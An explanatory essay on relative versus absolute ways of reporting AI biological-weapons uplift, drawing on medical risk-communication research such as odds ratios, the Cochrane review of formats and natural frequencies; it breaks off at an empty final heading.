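# Relative and absolute ways of reporting how much AI raises weapons risk

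## What uplift means and the numbers that can express it

In AI safety research, uplift is the difference between what a person can do with an AI system and what they can do without it. Most of the concern is about weapons, especially biological ones, and the usual question is whether a chatbot could bring someone with modest training closer to making a dangerous pathogen. Researchers have run trials to test this. Some report the result as a multiple, some as a difference between two percentages, and others go on to estimate the yearly chance of an attack or the expected number of deaths. These figures can give quite different impressions even when they come from the same evidence.

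### Why a trial needs a control group

AI companies test for uplift to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Many developers have committed to evaluating their models' biological capabilities, as Righetti describes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which includes checking whether a model helps people with virology tasks more than existing tools like the internet do. Governments also want to know whether AI provides uplift. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) starts from a 2023 US executive order that required the Secretary of Defense to study how AI can increase biosecurity risk.

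The comparison with existing tools matters because much biological knowledge is already public. Suppose 3 of 100 volunteers finish a hard laboratory task with a chatbot. Two of them, or even all three, might have finished it with a search engine. Measuring uplift therefore requires the success rate of similar people without AI as well as the rate with it.

A randomised controlled trial supplies that second number. Researchers recruit one pool of people and randomly choose who gets the AI system. The rest form the control group, who work on the same task, usually with only internet access. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in skill and motivation, apart from chance differences, so a gap in results larger than chance would produce points to the AI. Letting people choose their own group would bias the comparison, since keen early adopters of AI tend to be more skilled to begin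 with. Testing the same people before and after they get the AI would also bias it, because people improve with practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes both problems and notes that researchers use "baseline" loosely for either a control group or an earlier test of the same participants. Here the baseline is the success rate or probability without the AI system.

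"Uplift" has no settled meaning. According to the same guidelines, the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The guidelines prefer "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement, when AI might make no difference or worsen performance. The objection is fair, but the word is still widely used, and a trial can find an uplift of zero or less.

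Keeping a control group free of AI has become difficult. Search engines now have AI built in, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists this among the factors that make a control group less "clean". Participants may also use a commercial chatbot at home after the session, or share tips with someone in the other group. These problems generally make the two groups' results more similar, so the trial understates what the AI adds.

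### Five ways to state one result

In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, 2 succeed without AI and 3 succeed with it. The baseline success rate, p₀, is 0.02, and the success rate with AI, p₁, is 0.03.

| Measure | Formula | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 0.03 ÷ 0.02 = 1.5 |
| Percentage increase | 100 × (risk ratio − 1) | 100 × 0.5 = 50% more |
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point |
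| Odds ratio | [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] | (3 ÷ 97) ÷ (2 ÷ 98) ≈ 1.52 |
| One extra success per N people | N = 1 ÷ (p₁ − p₀) | 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 people |

These are standard measures from medicine. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024) describes most of them for people who review clinical trials. "Risk" here just means probability. The word is odd for an outcome like finishing a task, and Higgins and colleagues concede that a neutral term would be better, but they keep it by convention.

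The risk ratio and the percentage increase are relative measures that carry the same information, but they are easy to confuse. A risk ratio of 2.5 is an increase of 150 percent, not 250, because a ratio of 1 means no change. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio can't be calculated because the formula divides by zero. Statisticians then usually add 0.5 to every cell of the results table, which produces a ratio, but one that depends heavily on the added 0.5. The risk difference, which is an absolute measure, can be calculated without this adjustment.

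The odds ratio is the least intuitive of the five. Odds compare successes with failures rather than with everyone, so 3 successes in 100 people are odds of 3 to 97. When success is rare, nearly everyone fails, so the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, as 1.52 is to 1.5. The gap widens as success becomes more common. A rise from 40 to 60 percent also has a risk ratio of 1.5, but its odds ratio is 2.25, and a reader who mistakes that for a risk ratio will think the effect much larger than it was. Higgins and colleagues call this mistake "quite common" in published medical work. Odds ratios are hard to avoid because logistic regression, a common way to adjust for differences between participants, produces them.

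"One extra success per N people" adapts a medical measure called the number needed to treat. Irwig, Irwig and Trevena (2008), in *Relative risk, relative and absolute risk reduction, number needed to treat and confidence intervals*, give the example of a treatment that cuts bad outcomes in children from 20 to 12 percent. Eight children in every 100 benefit, so doctors must treat about 13 for one to benefit. In an uplift trial, the same calculation, 1 divided by the risk difference, gives the number of people who would need the AI for one more of them to succeed. Some readers find a number of people easier to picture than percentage points.

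Some trials score participants instead of passing or failing them. Average scores can also be compared in absolute or relative terms. If the control group averages 4 out of 10 and the AI group averages 5, the gain is 1 point (the difference in means) or 25 percent (from the ratio of means).

### Percent and percentage points

In the invented result, AI raised success from 2 percent to 3 percent, which can accurately be reported as a rise of 50 percent or of 1 percentage point. Writing "1 percent" instead of "1 percentage point" would strictly mean a rise from 2 percent to 2.02 percent, and writing "50 percentage points" instead of "50 percent" would mean a rise from 2 percent to 52 percent.

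The Journalist's Resource, which publishes tip sheets for reporters, gives the example of a diagnosis rate that climbs from 1 to 5 percent. That is a rise of 4 percentage points, or 400 percent, not 4 percent. It also cites the mathematician John Allen Paulos, who complained that most reports on a plan to divert part of a US payroll tax said it would take 2 percent of the tax. The plan would have cut the tax going to Social Security from 6.2 to 4.2 percent of income, a reduction of about a third.

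Specialists also write "percent" when they mean percentage points. Higgins and colleagues describe a risk difference of 0.02 as "2%", and Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, describe a drop from 10 to 5 percent as an absolute reduction of "5%". The context makes the meaning clear in both cases. The habit is riskier in work on AI and weapons, where readers may see only one sentence. In the abstract, Righetti refers to an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates able to make a virus such as influenza, but in the introduction asks what would follow if AI enabled "10% more" of them to do it. Righetti means percentage points, because the table shows the share rising from about 1 percent to about 11 percent. A reader who took "10% more" literally would think the share rose to only about 1.1 percent, a gain one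 hundredth the size.

### What a confidence interval adds

All five figures for the invented trial depend on a single extra success, which could easily have been a failure. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes around the estimate. With 100 people per group, the usual approximate formulas, which are rough with so few successes, give a 95 percent interval of about −3.3 to +5.3 percentage points for the risk difference and 0.26 to 8.8 for the risk ratio. These data are compatible with AI either tripling or halving the success rate. If the trial had enrolled 10,000 people per group and found the same percentages, the intervals would have narrowed to about 0.6 to 1.4 points for the risk difference and 1.26 to 1.79 for the risk ratio.

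The "95 percent" is easy to misread. It means that if researchers computed such intervals over and over in valid studies, 95 percent of them, on average, would contain the true effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this describes the long run of intervals, not any single one. Irwig and colleagues use the looser reading, that one can be "95 per cent certain" the truth lies inside the interval. Many people share it, and the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that a high proportion of respondents still overstate the certainty an interval gives. The calculation also assumes that the trial went to plan. If control participants secretly used a chatbot, the interval would not widen to reflect this, though its centre may well have shifted.

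Some papers disagree about whether uplift trials should aim for this kind of precision. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) ran volunteers through a test protocol and concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It favours a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour, since regulators are not currently waiting on one yes-or-no answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead asks for effect sizes with intervals and a stricter than usual threshold for new causal claims. Both papers consider a bare "significant" or "not significant" a poor summary, but even a rich description cannot be used in a calculation of risk. Walsh thinks it reasonable to assume that chatbots make some steps of an attack easier, and points out that a risk manager who does not know by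 how much can hardly judge whether the increase is acceptable.

### The quantity behind the number

The figures so far measure task success, which is the share of participants who complete a test task or their average score on it. Readers usually care more about attack probability and expected deaths. Attack probability is the chance that a defined kind of attack happens in a stated period, usually a year. Expected deaths are the average number of deaths per year, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

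A threat chain connects a test task to an attack. It is the series of steps that must all succeed before an attack causes harm, and Walsh's version has five, from the first idea to the use of the weapon. The overall chance of success is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Five steps with a 50 percent chance each give an overall chance of about 3.1 percent. If AI raises one step's chance from 50 to 75 percent and the other four stay the same, the overall chance rises to about 4.7 percent. Both the step and the whole chain become 1.5 times as likely to succeed, but the gain is 25 percentage points for the step and only about 1.6 for the chain.

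In real cases, AI may help at several steps, or at none of the steps that stop people. For this reason, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that analysts should study the whole chain, including access to materials and laboratories, and not only what a model knows. Walsh adds that any such chain may oversimplify some scenarios. Estimating the yearly probability of an attack also requires an estimate of how many people would try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

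Expected deaths are the probability that an attack succeeds multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For a notional attack that would kill 100,000 people, Walsh calculates 500 expected deaths per scenario at a probability of 0.5 percent and 1,700 at 1.7 percent. The two probabilities are derived from experts' scores for written answers in an OpenAI trial, so the example illustrates the calculation and is not a forecast.

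Any of the three quantities, including laboratory results and deaths, can be reported in either relative or absolute form. Righetti's estimates express each quantity both ways for a hypothetical future AI system that coaches people in both laboratory work and planning and has no added safeguards.

| Quantity | Without that AI | With it | Relative form | Absolute form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success: science graduates able to make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% | 11 times | 10 percentage points more |
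| Attack probability: a lone attacker causes an epidemic, per year | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 times | 0.9 percentage points more |
| Expected deaths per year from such attacks | 2,000 | 14,000 | 7 times | 12,000 more |

Someone writing a headline could quote "11 times" from this grid, and someone wishing to reassure could quote "0.9 percentage points", without misrepresenting Righetti's figures. The estimates are very uncertain, and the 90 percent range for the 14,000 deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000. That range is a credible interval, which describes how strongly the forecaster believes the true value lies within it, rather than a confidence interval from a trial.

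Both choices matter to someone deciding on safeguards. Blocking biology questions or delaying a release does harm, much of it to legitimate researchers, and the decision-maker has to weigh that harm against the harm prevented. "Seven times" is not enough for that comparison, because seven times a negligible risk may still be negligible. Higgins and colleagues note that nobody can judge a ratio without the baseline, and that absolute measures are particularly useful for trade-offs. Yet an absolute figure for the wrong quantity is not much better. If 10 more graduates in every 100 finish a laboratory task, the decision-maker still needs an estimate of how many people would misuse the skill and what would follow. Experiments in medicine show that the form of a number also affects judgement, and the effects can extend to decisions outside a study. In 1995 a British warning said that newer contraceptive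 pills doubled the risk of life-threatening blood clots. The increase was from 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000, but the alarm led to unwanted pregnancies and more abortions, as Zacher and colleagues recount.

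## Experiments on how relative and absolute figures change judgement

Researchers have run dozens of experiments in which they write one medical result in several formats and compare the decisions people make after reading each. People usually support a treatment more when the result is given as a relative figure than as an absolute one. Nobody can test whether different wording of the 1995 pill warning would have led fewer women to stop taking the pill.

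Most of the studies concern reductions in risk. The relative risk reduction is the share of the baseline risk that a treatment removes, and the absolute risk reduction is the drop in percentage points. A drug that cuts a risk from 2 percent to 1 percent has a relative risk reduction of 50 percent and an absolute risk reduction of 1 percentage point.

### The same evidence in different formats

Fahey, Griffiths and Peters (1995) posted a questionnaire to all 182 executive and non-executive members of 13 health authorities in the Anglia and Oxford region of England. They asked these members, who controlled public money, how willing they would be to fund mammography (breast cancer screening) and rehabilitation for heart patients. The evidence for each programme appeared in four formats: the relative risk reduction, the absolute risk reduction, the proportion of patients who stayed free of the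 bad outcome, and the number needed to treat. All four came from the same results, but members were significantly more willing to fund a programme when they saw the relative risk reduction.

The difference was larger for mammography, probably because death from breast cancer is a rarer outcome, so the same relative reduction gives a smaller absolute one. A treatment that removes 25 percent of a 20 percent risk lowers it by 5 percentage points, which still sounds respectable. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, cite the claim that mammography cuts the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25 percent. In the same data, that is 1 fewer death per 1,000 women, or 0.1 percentage points. Attacks with biological weapons are rarer still, so the two formats should give even more different impressions of that risk.

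Doctors have more practice with trial results, but the format affects them too. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* (Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld, 2013) reports a poll of 145 Swedish general practitioners at five lectures between 2007 and 2009. When asked whether they would take medication that cut their own risk of cardiovascular death over ten years by 50 percent, 68 percent said yes. When they heard shortly afterwards that the medication would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98 to 99 percent, only 18 percent said yes. In a second example, the share fell from 86 to 16 percent.

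These drops probably overstate the effect of relative figures. Besides replacing the relative figure with absolute ones, the 98-to-99 wording supplied the baseline and described survival instead of death. The same doctors also answered both versions in the same order, and Hagström and colleagues concede that it might have been better to show each doctor only one.

In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) recruited 2,978 adults online, mostly from North America and Norway, and asked them to imagine that a doctor had offered them statins for high cholesterol at $50 a month. Before learning how well statins work, participants rated from 0 to 100 how bad they would find heart disease, the monthly bill and a daily pill. A computer then randomly assigned each person one of six formats for presenting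 the drug's benefit. All six described the same effect, a 30 percent cut in a ten-year risk of 6 percent, which is an absolute reduction of about 2 percentage points.

Of the volunteers who saw the relative risk reduction, 74 percent decided to take statins, compared with 51 to 56 percent in the five groups that saw absolute formats. Because the formats were randomly assigned, this gap of about 20 points is a better guide to the effect of the format than the 50-point drop in Sweden. However, the volunteers were unusually well educated, with 63 percent reporting at least 17 years of education, so it is unclear how well the result applies to other people.

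Other experiments have found gaps of various sizes. *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) reports that Hux and Naylor (1995) found 88 percent of patients would take a cholesterol drug under a relative format and 42 percent under an absolute one. *What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) describes a study of patients with high blood pressure. Hardly any would have refused treatment after seeing the relative risk reduction, but 23 percent would have after seeing the absolute reduction, and 32 percent after seeing the number needed to treat. The direction is consistent, but these studies don't establish how large the gap would be in another field.

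### Pooled results

*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, by Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011), combines 35 of these experiments, with 83 comparisons. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Because the studies used different rating scales, the review converts each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers.

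| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of effect | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative against absolute risk reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative risk reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute risk reduction against number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

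A positive number favours the format named first, and brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means that the average reader of the relative figure was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those who read the absolute figure. The persuasion result is the firmest in the table. The interval for relative against absolute figures only just excludes zero for perceived size. There is no sign of a difference in understanding, although the interval is wide.

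People understood both percentages better than the number needed to treat. A smaller number means a stronger treatment, which is the reverse of what many readers expect. The equivalent measure for uplift trials, "one extra success per N people", has the same problem.

The Cochrane review found no overall difference between health professionals and the public. It rates the evidence as moderate in quality, partly because the studies measured stand-ins for real decisions, and none of the comparisons measured actual behaviour. The reviewers also searched for studies of policymakers but report including none, so they evidently did not count the health authority survey as one. That survey is therefore a single result about officials, with no pooled estimate to support it.

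An earlier review, *Presenting Risk Information* (Edwards, Elwyn and colleagues, 2001), compared several ways of changing a message and found the largest effects in comparisons of relative and absolute figures. Describing what people stand to lose, instead of what they stand to gain, had a modest effect on screening uptake (odds ratio 1.18). This suggests that the change in wording from dying to staying alive may explain only part of the Swedish drop, though agreeing to a screening test is a different decision from taking a drug for years.

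### When the figure describes an added harm

Uplift is an increase in the ability to do harm, so studies of treatment benefits are an imperfect match. Hembroff and colleagues tested how people respond to an increase. In the summer of 1997, interviewers telephoned 952 randomly selected adults in Michigan and described a friend who was very likely to get a crippling bone disease and a daily drug that would greatly reduce her chances. About 67 percent said they would recommend the drug.

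Some respondents then heard that the drug would "double her risk of breast cancer", while others heard the same change described as a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Among those who heard "double", the share recommending the drug fell by more than two-thirds, to below about 22 percent. The share also fell among those given the absolute figures, but by less.

The interviewers also said that the drug would reduce the friend's risk of heart disease "by more than half" or, in the absolute version, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500. On its own, this information persuaded some doubters, and its format made no apparent difference. The format mattered once respondents had to weigh the benefit against the cancer risk. The approximate percentages below are calculated from the ratios that Hembroff and colleagues report.

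| What respondents had heard | Share recommending the drug |
|---|---|
| Only that it prevents the bone disease | 67% |
| Also the cancer risk and the heart benefit, both in relative terms | about 22% |
| Also the cancer risk and the heart benefit, both in absolute terms | about 45% |
| Also the cancer risk in absolute terms and the heart benefit in relative terms | nearly 67% |

Among 10,000 women like the friend, the drug would cause 1 extra case of breast cancer and prevent 30 cases of heart disease. Someone who hears only "double" and "more than half" cannot work out these numbers and may reasonably think the harm outweighs the benefit.

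Hembroff and colleagues describe the choices made under the relative format as departures from rational decision-making. That seems too harsh. The scenario's invented figure of 1 in 10,000 had no time period and is far below the real lifetime risk, which is about 1 in 8 for American women. The relative format left this figure out, so a respondent who heard "double" and thought of the breast cancer rates she knew was right to worry.

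The pill scare was similar. The doubled risk of life-threatening blood clots amounted to 1 extra case per 7,000 women, or about 0.014 percentage points. A woman who gave up the pill without switching to another reliable method avoided that small extra risk but faced a much larger chance of an unwanted pregnancy.

The pill scare had no control group, and "life-threatening" might have frightened women whatever number came with it, so the episode doesn't prove that relative figures do damage, although people often cite it as proof. A regulator also had reason to take the increase seriously, since among a million women it means about 143 more clots. The Michigan survey is better evidence that "double" alarms people more than the matching absolute figures do, but the pill scare tells us more about how an alarming message can change what people do outside a study.

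### Mismatched framing

A writer can also selectively mix the two formats in one document. Brown and de Barra call it mismatched reporting when benefits appear in relative terms and harms in absolute terms, which makes the benefits look larger and the harms smaller. In their example, the US Preventive Services Task Force reported that screening by sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel, reduced the risk of death by 59 percent, and that the instrument perforated the bowel in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 examinations. Both statements may be true, but a reader cannot subtract one from the other. Brown and de Barra also cite research that found mismatched reporting in about half of cancer screening guidelines.

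The last row of the Michigan table shows the effect of mixing relative and absolute figures. When both figures were absolute, about 45 percent recommended the drug. When the interviewer gave the heart benefit as "more than half" but left the cancer risk at 2 in 10,000, support returned almost to its level before anyone mentioned cancer.

### Why relative figures persuade

One explanation is that people who read that a risk has doubled have to guess the baseline. Hembroff and colleagues think their respondents did this, and that they guessed too high for breast cancer. Moore and colleagues report that Americans overestimated causes of death that kill fewer than 10 people a year in the US, such as botulism, by a factor of almost 100. They underestimated the most common causes of death, and were about right for causes with around 1,000 deaths a year. If readers apply a ratio to a baseline that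 is too high, they will overestimate the increase.

The evidence suggests that stating the baseline does not remove the effect of relative figures. In *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, physicians judged a treatment more effective when they saw its relative risk reduction, even when the baseline was also given. Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, interviewed 1,519 Danes aged 40 or over about a drug to prevent heart attacks. Half were told that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years. The rest were told only that their risk was "slightly increased". Acceptance of the drug was 57 percent with the number and 58 percent without it. The researchers suggest that "slightly increased" may already have implied a risk close to 1 percent. Another possibility is that few people multiply the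 baseline by the relative reduction, even when they have both numbers.

A second explanation is that people value a change by its proportion. Cutting a risk from 2 percent to 1 percent halves it, which feels like more of an achievement than cutting it from 40 to 39 percent, although the same number of people benefit. Sorensen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gyrd-Hansen and others that tested this by keeping the absolute reduction fixed and varying the baseline. More people accepted the treatment when the baseline was lower and the proportional cut therefore larger.

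The Danish interviews also complicate this account. Each respondent heard one of six relative risk reductions, from 10 to 60 percent. Acceptance was 49 percent for the smallest reduction and between 58 and 60 percent for the others. With a baseline of 10 deaths in 1,000, a 20 percent reduction prevents 2 deaths and a 60 percent reduction prevents 6, yet the two attracted about the same support. People who valued proportions with any precision would have responded differently to them. But each respondent heard only one figure, and it is hard to judge whether 30 percent is a lot without another treatment to compare it with. Some may also have mistaken the figure for an absolute reduction, although Sorensen and colleagues doubt this was a major problem.

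Together, these results suggest that many readers get only the impression of a big effect from a relative figure. Relative risk reductions are nearly always larger numbers than absolute ones, and "30 percent" may sound substantial to someone who doesn't consider what it is a percentage of.

### Whether more persuasion means worse decisions

If 74 percent of people accept a treatment under one format and 53 percent under another, the format has changed some decisions, but we can't tell from the percentages which group decided better. Absolute figures may make a worthwhile drug sound pointless. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues tried to get around this problem by asking whether a format helps people choose in line with their own values, meaning the importance they attach to a treatment's good and bad effects. In *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects* (2008),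 they report a pilot with 770 participants and note that a more persuasive format is not necessarily better or worse by this standard.

This is why the statin trial collected ratings first. The researchers calculated a score for each person by taking the rating for heart disease and subtracting the ratings for the cost and the daily pill. People with high scores have more reason to take statins, so with a good format they should accept more often than people with low scores. The table below gives the acceptance rates that the trial's statistical model predicts at three scores.

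| Person's score | Relative format | Absolute formats combined |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile (cares less about avoiding heart disease) | 66% | 46% |
| Median | 76% | 55% |
| Upper quartile (cares more about avoiding heart disease) | 84% | 63% |

Carling and colleagues emphasise that the relative format increased acceptance whatever people's values were, and the table supports this, with an increase of about 20 points across the range of values. It also shows that choices followed values about equally closely under the relative and absolute formats, which is less damaging to relative figures. Between the lower and upper quartiles, acceptance rose by about 17 points under the relative format and about 16 under the absolute ones.

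People with the same values, facing the same risk, made different choices depending on the format, so by this criterion at least one group chose differently from how fully informed people would. The criterion doesn't identify which group, and treating the ratings as amounts that can be added and compared doesn't settle it either. The average participant rated heart disease at about 80 on a 100-point scale, the cost at 31 and the daily pill at 23. Reducing the chance of heart disease by 2 percentage points would then be worth 1.6 points, against certain burdens of 54, so the average participant should refuse statins and even 51 percent acceptance would be too high. More likely, people don't use the scale that way.

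Three other considerations favour the absolute formats, though none is decisive. The five absolute formats led to very similar acceptance rates. In the pilot, participants who were more numerate or had more education were more likely to decline statins. Cochrane also argues that relative figures alone do not allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms. This is the strongest of the three, because it does not depend on what people choose in experiments.

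Participants' preferences are a poor guide to which format to use. About half of the pilot's participants preferred the relative format after seeing all six formats. In the main trial, 30 percent preferred it, and very slightly more preferred natural frequencies (counts of people from one stated group).

Medicine still uses relative figures, and it has some reason to. Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo (2026), in *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, call relative measures essential for estimating treatment effects. They object that reports of heart and kidney trials commonly give results in this form, from which patients cannot directly learn how much they stand to gain.

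### Decisions about weapons risk

Officials and company staff, not patients, decide on AI safeguards. Their expertise is unlikely to protect them from the effect of format, since the effect appeared among Swedish doctors and English health authority members, and the pooled studies found no overall difference between professionals and the public. An official who reads "seven times" will probably be more alarmed than one who reads "0.9 percentage points", even though both describe Righetti's estimate of how much a future AI system could raise the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The same estimate would sound milder still in the wording of the Swedish lectures, as a fall from 99.85 to 98.95 percent in the chance of a year without such an epidemic.

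The size of the effect on government decisions is conjecture. Participants in these experiments made hypothetical choices, usually alone and within minutes, whereas a government department may spend months on a decision and have analysts who can convert between the two formats. This could shrink the effect, but it could also make little difference if the ratio is in the headline and the minister remembers only that.

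Weapons risk also differs from medical risk in how much the severity can vary. A patient considering statins knows roughly what a heart attack is, so the probability is most of what they still need to know. A weapons attack might kill nobody or a great many people, so a small absolute probability can sound reassuring even when the expected harm is large. In Righetti's estimates, the increase of 0.9 percentage points corresponds to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Both figures are absolute but give very different impressions, so the medical advice to prefer absolute figures doesn't settle which one an analyst should put first.

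Doctors can also look up how many patients like theirs have heart attacks, but the yearly chance of a biological attack is a rough estimate. Readers need this baseline, though they may trust it too much if a report includes it.

Mismatched framing carries over easily to AI risk because it depends only on arithmetic. Suppose a model cuts the time needed to design a vaccine by 40 percent and raises the yearly chance of an attack from 0.01 percent to 0.02 percent. Its developer could report the 40 percent cut and a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of an attack. A critic could report that the model doubles the chance of an attack and saves a few weeks on each vaccine. Both could be accurate, but neither gives a fair comparison, because each states one effect in relative terms and the other in absolute terms.

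The values criterion needs more adjustment, because an official chooses for other people and should not decide on personal preferences alone. Researchers could still follow the order of the statin trial. They could first ask officials how much added risk would justify a delay or a restriction, then show each of them the same uplift result in a randomly chosen format and see whose decisions matched their earlier answers. The officials would have to state their limits in some unit, and an official's limit of "twice the current risk" might not match the same official's limit in expected deaths.

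## Natural frequencies and very small probabilities

An absolute figure can be written in several ways. A yearly chance of 0.3 percent is also 3 in 1,000, 1 in 333, or about 3 percent over ten years. Some medical writers recommend counts of people instead of percentages. Natural frequencies, which are counts that start from one stated group and keep its base rates, make one kind of problem much easier. The evidence that other counts help is weaker, and all counts become awkward when the event is as rare as a biological attack.

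### A medical test in percentages and in counts

The best-known example concerns breast cancer screening. Suppose 1 percent of 40-year-old women who attend screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and for 9.6 percent of women without it. To find the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer, one can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

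(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8 percent

Most people guess far too high. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites an earlier study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70 and 80 percent.

The same information is easier to use as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. In total, 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer, which is again 7.8 percent (8 ÷ 103).

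The counts are easier to use because they all come from the same 1,000 women. Cancer is rare in that group, so the 8 is small compared with the 95, and the reader doesn't have to multiply by the base rate. The 80 percent figure doesn't reflect how rare cancer is, since it would be the same if half of all women had it. Rewriting it as "80 in 100 women with cancer" would not make the arithmetic easier, because the reader would still have to factor in the base rate separately.

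Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with natural frequencies. The researchers accepted an answer only if the number was right and the written working showed a valid method. They accepted 16 percent of answers with probabilities and 46 percent with natural frequencies. In a shorter version of the problems, which gave only the two numbers needed for the final division, they accepted 28 percent with probabilities and 50 percent with natural frequencies.

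McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, presented an early version of a meta-analysis of 90 effects from 30 papers. They found that natural frequencies clearly helped on average, but helped less when both formats came with pictures or when the problem was in its short version. In the meta-analysis they published in 2017, average performance was 4 percent with probabilities and 24 percent with natural frequencies. This sixfold improvement is larger than the roughly threefold improvement in Salzburg, but the gain of 20 percentage points is smaller than Salzburg's 30.

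Results vary a good deal between groups. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports on medical students, and *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports on people outside medicine. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* compares plain text with a tree diagram that splits the population in the problem step by step.

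| Who answered, or how they saw the problem | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the 2017 meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| Text only | 6% | 42% |
| Tree diagram only | 22% | 60% |

Even with natural frequencies, three-quarters of the people in the meta-analysis got the answer wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people turned the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck on the harder calculation. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025) reports that natural frequencies worked well for a single medical test but that odds worked better for several tests in a row.

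Psychologists disagree about why the format helps. Some think counts suit the mind because people evolved to learn from counts of events. Others think counts help by making it obvious which groups are part of larger ones, and that anything else that did so would help too. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, treat the two views as complementary and point out that training and numeracy also improve performance, including on problems stated in probabilities. For someone writing a report, the dispute matters less than the tree results, which suggest using counts and a diagram together.

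### Why "3 in 100" is not a natural frequency

Writing 3 percent as "3 in 100" produces what Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, call a simple frequency. It is not a natural frequency, because it states a single probability, with no base rate to combine and no arithmetic to simplify.

Medical writers often confuse the two. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* (Herxheimer, 2005) calls "a one in five chance" a natural frequency, and *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) applies the term to statements about "X out of 100 people like you". Both recommend such statements as easier to understand than percentages, but the large gains in the table come from a different task.

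Whether a single probability is given as a percentage or as a rate such as "10 in 100" seems to matter little. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 161 articles on how people react to single probabilities. Five findings of moderate or high credibility compared the two formats, and none detected a difference in how likely the event seemed. However, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) found that "x in 100" raised the perceived risk by 11 points compared with a percentage, and "x in 1,000" raised it by 13. The review's literature search ended in 2020, before that study was published, so the question isn't settled. Even if the format does change how large a risk seems, that would not show that people understand the risk better.

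A risk figure is clearer when the writer states whom it describes and over what period. Trevena and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells patients on the antidepressant fluoxetine that they have a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem. The doctor means 30 to 50 percent of patients, but some patients think it means a share of their own sexual encounters. "Every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" avoids this mistake, and so does the same sentence with "10 percent". Percentages may even be better for comparing two separate risks, because each risk is then one number instead of two.

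### Known faults of frequency formats

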